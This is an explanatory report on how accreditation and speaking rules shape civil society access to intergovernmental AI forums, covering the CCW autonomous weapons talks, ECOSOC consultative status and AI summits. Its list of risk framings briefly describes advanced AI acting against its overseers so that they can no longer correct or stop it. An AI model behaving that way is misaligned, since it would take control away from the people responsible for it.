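# Accreditation and Participation Rules in Multilateral AI Forums

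## What it takes to be heard in an intergovernmental meeting

Governments could not adopt an agenda when they opened the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) on 16 November 2026. The CCW is the treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over when observers may speak, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Its dispute was with the European Union, but the limits it wanted also covered civil society, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

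Accreditation and participation rules determine which outsiders may enter an intergovernmental meeting and what they may do there. The outsiders are mostly civil society organisations, which are neither governments nor companies, such as campaign groups, rights groups, research institutes and unions. The UN's legal term for most of those it admits is non-governmental organisation (NGO). They usually attend as observers, who may sometimes speak but take no part in decisions. States outside a treaty and international organisations such as the European Union can also be observers.

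Governments now discuss AI in weapons talks, in the UN's main bodies, at UN agencies and at summits, and the rules for taking part differ between them. In some of these forums, whoever writes the rules may also choose which dangers diplomats hear about. But "access" can mean several different things, and an organisation can have one of them without the others.

### Seven permissions

Participants need a badge to enter the building. In *Informal Open Consultations on CCW Protocol V and Group of Experts meeting* (2023), UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, described how to get one for two CCW meetings. An NGO or university wrote to the treaty's secretariat on headed paper, named its representatives and enclosed a summary of its work. Newcomers also had to describe their earlier dealings with the UN on disarmament. Everyone then registered online, the secretariat reviewed each registration,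 and those approved collected their badges on the first morning. Anyone attending both meetings needed a separate badge for each.

That procedure covered public sessions only, so it did not guarantee a place in the room for other sessions. States can close a session or continue in informal mode, where the formal rules do not apply and there is often no webcast or official record. The November 2026 conference ended with states haggling over the last drafts in a closed-door meeting, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

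A UN working group on ammunition management, which met in New York in 2023, offers an unusually clear example of rules for speaking, although it had nothing to do with AI. The United Nations' *Aide Memoire for Non-Governmental Organizations* (2023) reproduces the group's rule on NGOs. Accredited NGOs could attend every open meeting and address the states at one meeting reserved for the purpose, which was not to coincide with any other. For the February session, the organisers planned two hours on a Tuesday morning for statements of three minutes each, and NGOs were to share that time with international and regional organisations. NGOs were to arrange their speeches through a single network, IANSA, which works on small arms. UN Web TV would not broadcast the meeting because it was informal.

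States wrote that rule for a 2001 conference on small arms and added a closing clause so that it would set no precedent for other UN conferences, but the ammunition group adopted it two decades later. The CCW High Contracting Parties (2025) recorded that the CCW's working group on autonomous weapons, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), likewise uses rules borrowed from an earlier CCW conference.

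Some ways of circulating a document carry more official weight than others. NGOs at the ammunition talks could send papers for publication on the group's website, or hand out material outside the conference room at their own expense. In the CCW, the best outcome is a numbered working paper, which appears in the same list as those of states. Practice there is looser than the written instructions suggest. UNODA addressed its instructions on working papers for the treaty's 2025 annual meeting to states alone, yet the ninth paper on the list came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role under the laws of war. The UNODA list for the 2026 autonomous weapons talks has five working papers, including one from the ICRC and one from an NGO, the Human Flag Association.

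A side event is a talk or panel held alongside the meeting, with no part in its decisions. At the ammunition talks, an NGO needed a member state to sponsor its event to get it on the official calendar. For the 2023 CCW meetings, UNODA asked only for a room request two weeks ahead and did not guarantee that a room would be available.

Outsiders are almost never allowed to join the drafting, though they can come close. In January 2026 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, held an online consultation with observers on his draft text. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes participants working through it clause by clause. Some wanted an explicit ban on systems that target people. Others criticized a paragraph that would let states acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. They could argue about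 the wording as closely as any delegate, but they could not withhold agreement, which is most of the power a delegate has in a body that decides by consensus.

The last permission is a place on the organisers' programme, which matters most at summits and UN agencies' large public events. A speaking slot there can reach a larger audience than a three-minute statement in Geneva, but it gives the speaker no right to a say in the outcome.

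A hypothetical NGO in Maputo has four people who study military drones and the workers who label images to train them. It applies to attend weapons talks that use the ammunition group's rule. It lacks consultative status, the standing recognition that would spare it a separate application, so the chair lists its name for the states under a no-objection procedure, which admits it unless a state objects. No state objects, and the NGO sits through the open meetings, speaks for three minutes off camera and gets its paper onto the website. It finds no state to sponsor a lunchtime event, and its researchers are shut out on Thursday when the delegates negotiate the text in closed session.

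A few months later, the same NGO wins a panel slot at an AI summit, then learns that the host is excluding civil society on the day the presidents and prime ministers attend. Back in Maputo, it joins a chair's online consultation and comments on treaty language without a badge. These permissions are only roughly ranked, since an organisation can have a higher one without having those below it.

Several parties control access to a meeting, and approval from one does not bind the others. Member states write the rules, and under a no-objection procedure a single state can block an applicant. The secretariat, the permanent staff, handles letters, badges, rooms and websites. A chair has discretion over extra consultations and, at the ammunition talks, could also invite expert briefers. The host country controls visas for every meeting and, at a summit, its government also controls the guest list.

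### Four kinds of meeting

How much each of these people matters depends on the kind of meeting.

| Kind of meeting | Example | Who controls access | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty meeting | CCW review conferences and the GGE | States parties through the rules of procedure; the secretariat for registration | Reports, mandates, sometimes new treaty law |
| UN organ, or a process it sets up | General Assembly, Security Council, Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Member states, through resolutions and rules; chairs and secretariats for the details | Resolutions, or summaries with no binding force |
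| Agency conference | Meetings of the International Telecommunication Union | The agency's member states for formal conferences; its secretariat for public events | Standards and agency decisions, or a programme of talks |
| Host-run summit | Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi | The host government | Voluntary declarations |

Access varies considerably within each row. The rules that UNODA publishes for the treaty banning cluster munitions name the Cluster Munition Coalition, a group of NGOs, as an observer in the same sentence as the UN and the ICRC, so it doesn't need to apply as an unknown organisation. Being part of a UN process does not guarantee NGOs this privilege. The General Assembly set up a working group on the security of information technology in 2018, which was meant to be the UN's first open forum on that subject. Global Partners Digital (2020), a digital rights organisation,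 found that states had consistently excluded important non-governmental participants from the group's substantive sessions.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025, is easier to enter. Civil society and companies may take part if they register, but the arrangements can change between sessions, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* warns organisations not to assume that admission to one session carries over to the next. The co-chairs write a summary that is not negotiated, and the same guide notes that this reduces its political weight.

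Summits have no standing rules. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point to the absence of a secretariat or any common framework that passes from one host to the next. They ran an event around the New Delhi summit and credit India with giving civil society meaningful access. But they object that the host granted this access and could withdraw it, and that panels had little connection to the declaration.

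On this evidence, outsiders get in more easily when less is at stake in the text being negotiated. This is only a tendency, and the cluster munitions treaty is a large exception. Still, a long list of civil society speakers may not mean that they had influence.

### Six accounts of the danger

Outsiders come with different ideas of what is wrong. A risk framing is an account of what is dangerous about AI, to whom and why, that implies what governments should do. Six of them recur in these meetings:

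- Loss of control of advanced AI: very capable systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. The usual demands are limits on development and compulsory safety testing.
- Misuse and security: criminals, armed groups or hostile states use AI for cyberattacks, say, or to build weapons. Governments should restrict access to dangerous capabilities and strengthen defences.
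- Present harms to rights and work: people already suffer from surveillance, biased decisions, bad working conditions or lost jobs. This calls for enforceable rights, audits and labour protection.
- Humanitarian law and human dignity in war: a machine that selects and attacks people may break the rules that protect civilians, and many hold that it degrades its victims even when it breaks none. The remedy is a treaty with prohibitions and a duty of human control.
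- Concentration of corporate power: a few companies own the models and computing power on which everyone else depends. Competition law and public alternatives follow from that.
- Unequal access to AI: poorer countries lack the computing power, data and skills to benefit, and have little say in the rules. They need money, training and open technology.

A forum's agenda favours some issues over others before anyone applies for accreditation. Hickok and colleagues describe the first three summits as focused on frontier risks, safety research and public interest AI, whereas New Delhi put access and sovereignty first and, in their judgement, fell short on human rights. Global Partners Digital's guide lists the Global Dialogue's four thematic clusters as AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. No cluster title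 mentions weapons or corporate power, so a speaker who wants to raise either has to fit it under one of these headings.

One organisation may use several framings. The Future of Life Institute is best known for warning about the loss of control of advanced AI. But its founder, Max Tegmark, made a humanitarian argument when the November 2026 conference ended without a commitment to binding rules, protesting that autonomous weapons were enabling atrocities, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The invented group in Maputo would speak about the laws of war in Geneva and about data workers at a summit. Measuring which framings got in therefore requires reading the statements, because a count of the organisations admitted is a poor guide.

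### From a rule to a text

The claim that access rules filter what diplomats hear about AI combines four claims: that the rules change who attends, that attendance changes what speakers say in the room, that what they say changes what delegates take up, and that what delegates take up changes the text. Each could be true or false independently of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Researchers can study how a rule affects attendance by comparing participant lists before and after it changes, or by comparing how the same organisations fare in two forums. Refusals matter as much as admissions, and they are harder to find.

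Attending a meeting does not guarantee that an organisation will voice all its concerns. If it has only three minutes to speak and a network is coordinating the speakers, it may leave out its less familiar concerns, so a framing can be lost even though no state has excluded anybody. Conversely, a friendly government sometimes makes the argument of an NGO that the rules kept out of the meeting, so the NGO's framing is still heard.

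Uptake, meaning that a state adopts an idea because civil society proposed it, is the hardest step to prove. A delegate who repeats a campaign's phrase may have picked it up from the campaign, or from a newspaper, a ministry or another government. Scholars of NGO influence have long had trouble with this. The best evidence would be a state adopting a demand that only civil society had made, along with a record of contact between the two.

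States can accept an observer's argument and still fail to get it into the agreed text, as happened at the November 2026 CCW conference. Løvold, whose newsletter comes from an advocacy group that wants a treaty, reports that early in the week a clear majority of states backed negotiating a binding protocol. By Saturday morning they had settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. Most governments in the room already accepted the case for binding rules, so more generous rules on observers would not have saved the proposal for a protocol.

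The claim that accreditation and participation rules filter what diplomats hear is strongest where a rule keeps an organisation out and nobody else in the room presents its framing of the issue. If someone else does present it, the rule was still unfair to the organisation but made little difference to what diplomats knew.

### Barriers before the rules

Travel costs and visa requirements keep many organisations from attending meetings whose rules might admit them. For the 2023 CCW meetings, UNODA offered no help with travel or accommodation costs, and observers had to arrange their own Swiss visas. The CCW has a sponsorship programme, but the High Contracting Parties tie its goals to participation by states that have joined the treaty. To speak for perhaps three minutes, a group in Maputo has to get a visa and pay for flights and a week in a Geneva hotel, while a group with an office in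 Geneva pays only for local transport.

Language is also a barrier. UN Web TV streams formal CCW meetings in the six official UN languages, which do not include Portuguese, and viewers cannot take the floor through it. Written submissions, which the Global Dialogue invited before its 2026 session, cost less than attending, but someone still has to write them well in a language diplomats read.

Short notice is another obstacle, and it falls mainly on newcomers, because regular participants know the dates long before and book early. The CCW's secretariat sent out practical information for the annual meeting of 12 November 2025 on 23 October, twenty days ahead. For the two GGE sessions of 2026, it gave five weeks' and nine weeks' notice. Documents can also arrive late. The GGE's revised draft report appeared on 3 September 2026, the day before the session closed, which left little time for anyone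 who had to consult colleagues at home. Hickok and colleagues found that unclear procedures at the summits led to last-minute engagement. They expect fewer participants from Africa, Asia and Latin America when the series moves to Geneva, unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to bring them.

An organisation that stays away for these reasons does not appear in any record of refusals, so a forum can truthfully report that it turned nobody away even if it heard only from those who could afford to attend.

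## ECOSOC consultative status and accreditation for single meetings

An NGO that wants to attend UN meetings regularly can apply for consultative status with the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 states that coordinates the UN's economic and social work. Article 71 of the UN Charter lets the Council make arrangements for consulting NGOs, while other Charter provisions let UN agencies and states outside the Council take part in its deliberations without a vote. *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), usually called resolution 1996/31, sets out the detailed rules for NGOs. It calls the difference between participation and consultation fundamental and says that the arrangements for NGOs should not turn ECOSOC into a general forum for discussion.

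ECOSOC consults NGOs because some have expert knowledge it can use and others represent important parts of public opinion. An institute that studies how people might lose control of advanced AI could qualify for consultative status through its expertise, and a federation of trade unions could qualify because it represents its members.

### Eligibility and the three classes of status

An applicant must work on the economic, social, health, cultural or human rights questions that ECOSOC covers, and its aims must conform to the UN Charter. It needs a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution, and its members must control its policies by voting or a comparable process. Most of its money should come from members or national affiliates. If it has other sources of income, it must justify them to the NGO Committee, the 19 states that examine applications on ECOSOC's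 behalf. It must also declare any government money. If the applicant works in only one country, the Committee consults that country's government, and the applicant may respond to its comments.

These conditions suit federations with dues-paying members better than research institutes. A think tank on AI risk typically has a board, a few large donors and no members, so it must first justify its funding. This is only an inconvenience, since the Ford Foundation and Chatham House, the London think tank, both have consultative status.

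General status is for large organisations with members in many countries that work on most of what ECOSOC does. Special status is for organisations with expertise in a few fields. The Roster lists organisations that ECOSOC or the Secretary-General expects to be useful occasionally. At the end of 2022, 142 organisations had general status, 5,229 had special status and 966 were on the Roster, according to ECOSOC's *List of non-governmental organizations in consultative status* (2023). An AI organisation would normally apply for special status.

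| | General | Special | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Public meetings of ECOSOC and its commissions | The same | Meetings in its own field |
| Written statements to ECOSOC | Up to 2,000 words | Up to 500 words | Up to 500 words, by invitation |
| Written statements to commissions | Up to 2,000 words | Up to 1,500 words | Up to 1,500 words, by invitation |
| Speaking in ECOSOC | One statement, if the NGO Committee recommends it and ECOSOC agrees | Only on a subject that no ECOSOC body covers, if the Committee recommends it | No provision |
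| Speaking in commissions | The commission may consult it | The same | At the commission's request, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
| Proposing agenda items | Yes | No | No |

An NGO can submit a longer text, but the UN will normally circulate only a summary. The right to propose agenda items is also limited. An NGO with general status must notify the Secretary-General 63 days before a commission's session and submit its proposal with documents 49 days before. Two thirds of the states voting must then agree to include the item. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an internet rights network with general status, could propose an AI item this way, but Access Now, a digital rights group, could not because it has only special status.

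The United Nations tells prospective applicants that consultative status also lets organisations meet delegations and UN officials outside the meeting room and organise side events. Organisations with status also get passes to UN buildings, which help their representatives find diplomats between meetings.

ECOSOC consultative status does not give an NGO the right to speak in the Security Council, which invites its own briefers, or in the CCW, the decision-making bodies of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) or the AI summits, which all admit outsiders on their own terms. Most discussion between governments about autonomous weapons and frontier AI has therefore taken place in forums where consultative status carries no speaking rights.

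### From application to decision

An NGO applies online. According to the United Nations' *Procedure for NGOs applying for consultative status with ECOSOC*, it must answer 21 questions and supply documents that include its latest financial statements. The NGO Branch, the UN office that serves the Committee, checks the file in the months between the June deadline and the session, and may ask for clarifications (UN NGO Branch, 2015). Only complete applications go to the Committee. The applicant is then invited to send up to two people to New York.

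The Committee reviews applications in January and May. According to the United Nations' (2026) automatic transcript of the opening meeting in May 2026, the vice-chair proposed one minute for each new application and two for each one left over from earlier sessions. At that pace, all 463 applications would take less than fourteen hours. The vice-chair read out each name and asked for comments. If nobody spoke, the Committee recommended special status within seconds. If a delegate asked a question, the vice-chair said the Committee would pass it to the organisation, and went on to the next name.

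Some of the questions were trivial. Pakistan asked one applicant for a working web address. Armenia asked another to list its environmental projects and name their funders. The United Kingdom asked the Chongqing Renewable Energy Source Society why administration took up more than 70% of its budget. Applicants who had come to New York could also answer questions in person between 5 and 6 p.m., for up to ten minutes each.

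If an applicant's answer does not satisfy the members before the session ends, the Committee defers the application to the next session, where any member can ask another question. The Committee rarely refuses an application. ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024) records two refusals and 323 deferrals. An applicant that fails to answer three reminders has its file closed, though it may apply again. If the Committee has considered an application on its substance, it normally will not consider a new one from the same applicant until the second year after that session.

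The Committee only makes recommendations, and ECOSOC decides on those from January in April and those from May in July. *How to apply for consultative status with ECOSOC*, guidance from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), says that ECOSOC departs from the recommendations only in very rare cases. The United Nations (2026) gave 21 and 22 July as the dates of ECOSOC's decision for the May 2026 session.

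One government on the Committee can delay an applicant for as long as it keeps asking questions and nobody forces a vote, because the Committee usually proceeds by asking whether anyone objects. No member has a formal veto, however. The Committee can vote, and ECOSOC can overrule it.

A new NGO waits years for consultative status even if its application goes smoothly, because it must have existed for two years when the UN receives the application, and the deadline is 1 June of the year before the review. For example, an AI safety group registered on 15 March 2024 would have turned two in March 2026 and could apply by 1 June 2026. The Committee could recommend it in January 2027, and ECOSOC could grant it status in April 2027, the earliest possible date for any group founded in 2024 and three AI summits after this group registered.

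A group that registered on 15 September 2024 had not existed long enough to apply by the June 2026 deadline. It has to apply by 1 June 2027, for a review in January 2028 and a decision in April 2028. One deferral would move that decision to July 2028, and a second would move it to the spring of 2029.

### The sessions of 2026

At its regular session in January and February 2026, the Committee recommended 148 of 237 new applicants (62.4%) but only 66 of 381 deferred ones (17.3%), or 214 of 618 overall. At the resumed session that began in May, it approved 71 of 102 new applications and 19 of 361 deferred ones (about 5%), or 90 of 463 overall. These figures come from *UN NGO Committee resumed session* by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a group that supports rights defenders at the UN. ISHR described the 5% approval rate for deferred applications as a record low.

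The record applies only to deferred applications. Across all applications, the Committee approved 35% in January 2026 and 19% in May. It had approved 26% in January 2024, according to figures in ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 regular session* (2024), and 22% at the following session. The figures in ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2025 resumed session* (2025) work out to 28%. The approval rate was therefore comparatively high at the first session of 2026, while the rate at the second was slightly lower than at the equivalent session in 2024.

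A new applicant that attracts no questions has a good chance of approval, but that chance falls sharply after a deferral. This is partly because the backlog contains weak applications as well as those that a government dislikes, and because some applicants give up. In May the Committee closed 49 files because the organisations had stopped replying, and it approved fewer than half that many deferred applicants. ISHR reports that two of the 49 had answered questions for over eight years before they stopped.

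A few governments ask most of the questions. In *The UN NGO Committee*, CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, reports that China, India and Pakistan asked almost half of the 647 questions in the January session. ISHR puts their share in May at over half.

Repeated deferral of the same applicant is better evidence of obstruction than those shares, because a conscientious examiner would also ask more questions than a lazy one. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, faced questions from India for 15 years after it applied, longer than any ordinary check of an organisation's accounts would take. It obtained status in 2022, after its supporters took the case to ECOSOC itself. The case also shows that a determined group with allies can obtain status despite repeated deferral by the Committee, if it can wait that long.

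A lack of money is now slowing the process too. The officer in charge of the NGO Branch told the Committee in May that the number of new applications might seem low compared with earlier years, and that the strain on her office was increasingly affecting its work. The Committee had given up one meeting because of the UN's cash shortage, and the Branch's department had paid for the webcast as a one-off. According to CIVICUS, an early adjournment in January led to the cancellation of the question-and-answer session after some small organisations had travelled to New York for it.

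### Vetting and obstruction

Governments have some good reasons to question NGOs. At the May meeting, the United Kingdom asked one applicant how it could be a non-profit organisation when Hong Kong's company register listed it as a private company limited by shares. It also asked a green finance centre in Shenzhen how it kept its work separate from that of a related business. Algeria pursued four NGOs that already had status, and said people had spoken for one of them at the Human Rights Council without appearing on its lists of representatives. India complained of "tainted NGOs" that let outsiders use their access.

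The resolution supports much of this. It requires applicants to reveal their donors and doesn't count organisations set up by governments as NGOs. It also lets ECOSOC suspend or withdraw status for a pattern of acts against the Charter, including politically motivated acts against member states. China told the Committee that NGOs should respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of states and avoid anything that undermines their "security and interests". The Charter protects sovereignty and territorial integrity, but a test based on a government's interests goes further than the resolution and could exclude almost any critic.

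The critics accept that someone has to check applications but object to how the Committee does it. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other organisations argued in a joint statement on APC's website that Committee members ask politically motivated questions about things the resolution does not require. They called the resulting deferrals "de facto rejections" and said they especially affect groups concerned with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Drug policy groups have similar complaints. VNGOC's *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026) reports a letter from the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs and 125 organisations citing applicants that had waited years despite answering every question.

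The All China Women's Federation, which the Chinese Communist Party leads, has had status since 1995. This suggests that vetting is not the main purpose, since one would expect vetting to keep out organisations that governments control. The Committee can also act quickly when its members want it to. In January 2026 Algeria accused an Italian organisation, Il Cenacolo, of making politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council, and a Geneva-based group, CIRAC, of selling passes. Four days later Algeria called for a vote. CIRAC had sent its reply in French that morning, and Switzerland, an observer, asked for time to translate it. Eleven of the 19 members voted to recommend withdrawing Il Cenacolo's status and suspending CIRAC's for a year.

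In April 2026, ECOSOC elected 19 states to the Committee for the next four-year term. CIVICUS classes 13 of them as having "closed or repressed" civic space. That is its own rating, and it campaigns for reform, but it is a matter of record that only 20 states stood for the 19 seats. Pakistan will leave the Committee at the end of 2026, China and India will stay, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates will join.

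In CIVICUS's *The NGO Committee must be reformed*, Maithili Pai of ISHR proposes changes that would not require a new system. Applicants could answer questions by video, Committee members could be limited to questions about the criteria in the resolution, and UN staff could do more of the technical assessment. Pai's longer-term options include creating an independent expert body or handing the decision to the Secretariat. Reform is difficult because the Committee's members would have to agree to give up some of their power. China told the Committee in May that states must lead any reform, gradually and by consensus. The United Kingdom wants clearer rules on withdrawing status, with reasonable deadlines for replies, and ISHR says Algeria too asked the Committee to define its standards of due process.

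The pattern of complaints suggests that groups working on some AI risks would obtain status more easily than others. An NGO that documents a government's use of facial recognition against a minority gives that government a reason to ask questions, while a group that warns about loss of control of AI systems in general accuses no state. This is an inference from other fields, and there are exceptions. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, obtained status in 2022, and the Committee recommended Data Privacy Brasil in 2025.

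### Which AI organisations have status

At the end of 2022, several organisations whose work includes AI had consultative status, among them APC, Access Now and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had gained it in 2020. Two disarmament groups also had consultative status. They were the Acronym Institute for Disarmament Diplomacy and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons and was listed under its legal name.

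The Future of Life Institute was not on it. It was founded in 2014, so the two-year rule does not explain its absence. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works on frontier AI diplomacy, was founded in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, and was still too young to have status by then. Neither institute is among the 405 organisations that the Committee recommended at its two 2024 sessions and its resumed 2025 session, nor is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group. Any of the three could have obtained status through the 2023, January 2025 or 2026 sessions, which those lists do not cover.

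The lists of successful applicants are weak evidence that states have kept AI safety groups out, because they do not show who applied. A small institute may decide that 500-word statements to ECOSOC are not worth years of paperwork. The groups that do have status had a long head start, and most obtained it for work that had little to do with AI. The lists support only the narrower claim that in 2022, people who worried about digital rights or weapons could rely on organisations with consultative status, while the best-known organisation warning about loss of control did not have it.

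The Future of Life Institute also took part in UN work on AI as "co-champion" of the AI recommendation in the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a UN plan for technology policy, according to its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022). In that role, it hosted a consultation on AI and peace in September 2020, where participants discussed how to link AI with disarmament. Few NGOs with special consultative status get to organise a discussion of their own main concern as part of a UN process.

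### Admission to a single meeting

An organisation without consultative status can apply to attend a particular conference under Resolution 1996/31, whose procedure is fairly favourable to applicants. NGOs with status are accredited "as a rule" if they ask. Others send the conference secretariat their accounts, a list of their governing body's members with nationalities, and an explanation of why their work is relevant. The secretariat circulates the applications to states, which have 14 days to comment, and forwards any comments to the NGO for a reply. The secretariat then recommends whether to admit the NGO, giving reasons if it recommends against admission.

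The states preparing the conference must decide within 24 hours of taking up the recommendations. If they don't, the NGO gets interim accreditation. Delay therefore helps the applicant here but hurts it in the NGO Committee.

States often choose a no-objection procedure instead when they set the terms for a new UN process. Unless those terms allow for a vote, a single objection before the deadline keeps an organisation out. The objecting state may not have to give reasons, and the applicant may never learn which state objected. The applicant usually has no right of reply like the one in resolution 1996/31.

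Disagreement over access has disrupted the UN's talks on cyber security. Global Partners Digital had already complained about exclusions from the working group that the General Assembly created in 2018. States still disagreed about access when the group's successor, set to run from 2021 to 2025, met in March 2022. *UN OEWG 2021-2025* (2022), a report by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, describes how the argument dominated the opening of the session. The United Kingdom proposed that states not adopt the programme of work and continue informally until they had settled the question. Fourteen other states and the European Union agreed.

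Russia replied that the group's mandate allowed it to work with NGOs but did not require it to. Iran thought an informal session would undermine the group's status, and Brazil, Indonesia and Russia wondered whether statements made in one would count towards the final report. India suggested using the previous group's rules for one year. France and Russia supported this, but there was no consensus. Russia was also willing to consider the rules of the ammunition working group. Austria objected that states had agreed not to treat those rules as a precedent, and that small arms and cyberspace were too different to compare. The chair eventually suspended the meeting, and the delegates continued informally.

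States reached a compromise that April. NGOs with consultative status could attend by notifying the secretariat, while all others were subject to a no-objection procedure that let a state object without giving reasons. Before the July session, Russia objected to more than two dozen organisations, and Ukraine objected to several Russian ones. The rule did not distinguish expert bodies from government fronts, so each side could use it against organisations it associated with the other.

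It is harder to say what the remaining delegates missed. Fifteen governments had been willing to delay the programme of work over access, and they could repeat the excluded organisations' arguments in the meeting, so those organisations lost less than ones without such allies would have.

For AI groups, the compromise shows that consultative status is useful mainly because it protects them from a single state's objection. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets civil society register, so the issue does not arise there in the same way. But if states applied the cyber group's rule to future talks on frontier AI, Access Now, which has consultative status, could attend by writing to the secretariat, while an AI safety institute still waiting for status could attend only if none of the UN's 193 member states objected.

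## The Geneva autonomous weapons talks and the right of observers to speak

Since 2022, Russia has repeatedly delayed the start of CCW meetings, and since 2023 its main complaint has been about when observers may speak. It can cause these delays because the parties decide by consensus, even on the agenda.

### The treaty, the expert group and consensus

The CCW deals with weapons that governments consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty is a framework, and most of the restrictions are in five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines or incendiary weapons. Governments that want the CCW to limit autonomous weapons are therefore asking for a sixth protocol. The parties meet every year, and every fifth year they hold a review conference instead. The protocols on mines and booby traps and on explosives left behind by war have their own annual conferences. Observers may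 attend all of these meetings, according to the United Nations.

The parties created the GGE at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016. Any party may take part, and most of the people in the room are ordinary delegates, although the group's name suggests a small panel of specialists. It usually meets for ten days a year and reports to the parties, who decide what it does next.

The wording of the GGE's mandate determines whether delegates may negotiate a treaty or only discuss what one might contain. At the end of 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). For 2024 to 2026 its task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, noted in a briefing before the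 last session.

The CCW decides by consensus, which means that the chair proposes a decision and declares it adopted if no party objects. A government that dislikes the proposal can let it pass without endorsing it, but a single objection stops it. The CCW's parties do not vote, unlike the members of the NGO Committee in New York. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus used to be an aspiration and is now a condition for doing anything. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, quotes this criticism and notes that many other forums let a majority settle procedural questions.

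Each meeting must adopt an agenda and adopt or confirm its rules of procedure before formal work can begin. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore hold up the meeting at this stage.

### What the rules allow

The oldest rules on observers come from the conference that negotiated the CCW. The United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure* (1979) gave different outsiders different rights:

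| Rule | Who | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | Invited national liberation movements | Participate in the deliberations as observers |
| 47 | UN bodies and other invited intergovernmental organisations | Participate in the deliberations as observers |
| 48 | The ICRC | The same, so that the conference could use its expertise |
| 49 | Invited NGOs | Sit as observers, and speak on matters of special competence if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved |
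| 50 | All of these | Submit written statements for the secretariat to distribute, in the languages and numbers of copies they supplied |

Under these rules an intergovernmental organisation had a stronger right to speak than an NGO. To speak, an NGO needed an invitation and the meeting's approval, which a single state could block if the meeting decided by consensus. Its written statements had to concern a subject in which it had special competence. Plenary and committee meetings were public unless the delegates decided otherwise, while working groups normally met in private.

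Review conferences have since adopted their own rules, which the annual meetings and the GGE normally just confirm. The rules for conferences on the mines protocol still cover intergovernmental organisations, the ICRC, NGOs and written statements in the same order as the 1979 rules. The GGE has worked under the rules of the Sixth Review Conference, held in 2021. Its 2022 report records that the European Union, the ICRC and the UN's disarmament research institute participated "in accordance with the rules of procedure". The next paragraph lists the NGOs that participated and does not mention the rules. This difference fits the old distinction, though it may only be a drafting habit.

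Chapter 10 of the rules for the annual meetings covers observers, and governments disagree about what it means. Russia maintains that it gives observers no automatic right to speak in formal plenaries, while Austria sees a clear intention that they take an active part in the deliberations. Both can find support in the 1979 text, Russia in the rule on NGOs and Austria in the rules on intergovernmental organisations and the ICRC. This is awkward for Russia because the EU, the observer it most wants to restrain, falls under the rules that support Austria's reading.

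In practice, chairs treated NGOs much more generously than rule 49 required. At the annual meeting of November 2022, Stop Killer Robots and the Egyptian group Maat spoke directly after the states, before delegates moved on to finances. In the discussion of how parties were implementing the treaty, the ICRC was the first to speak after the secretariat. This speaking order comes from Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2022). Much of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from reports by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

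NGOs also sat through the late sessions of 2018 and 2019 in which the GGE negotiated and adopted its reports. But they had no written guarantee of this access, which depended on chairs offering it and governments not objecting.

### The disputes of 2022

The GGE met on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia refused to let the meeting begin formally. It argued that sanctions had made it harder for its experts to travel from Moscow and that this amounted to discrimination. Germany replied that the journey was less convenient but still possible, so Russia had chosen to leave its experts at home. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom recalled that Covid rules had prevented it from attending the review conference three months earlier, and that it had not held up the conference. *We will not weaponise our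 way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022) reports that this argument took two of the session's five days.

The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then moved the talks into informal mode, which ended the recording and the live webcast. The campaign asked for the webcast to continue and the chair supported the request, but Russia blocked it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022). Observers in Geneva could stay, and the campaign made a statement, but observers elsewhere could no longer follow the talks. Acheson had to rely on second-hand accounts for the last three days.

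Delegates still heard the case for a treaty during those days. Ten governments, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, presented a roadmap towards a binding protocol. The United States and five allies proposed voluntary principles, and the United Kingdom suggested a document explaining how existing law applies.

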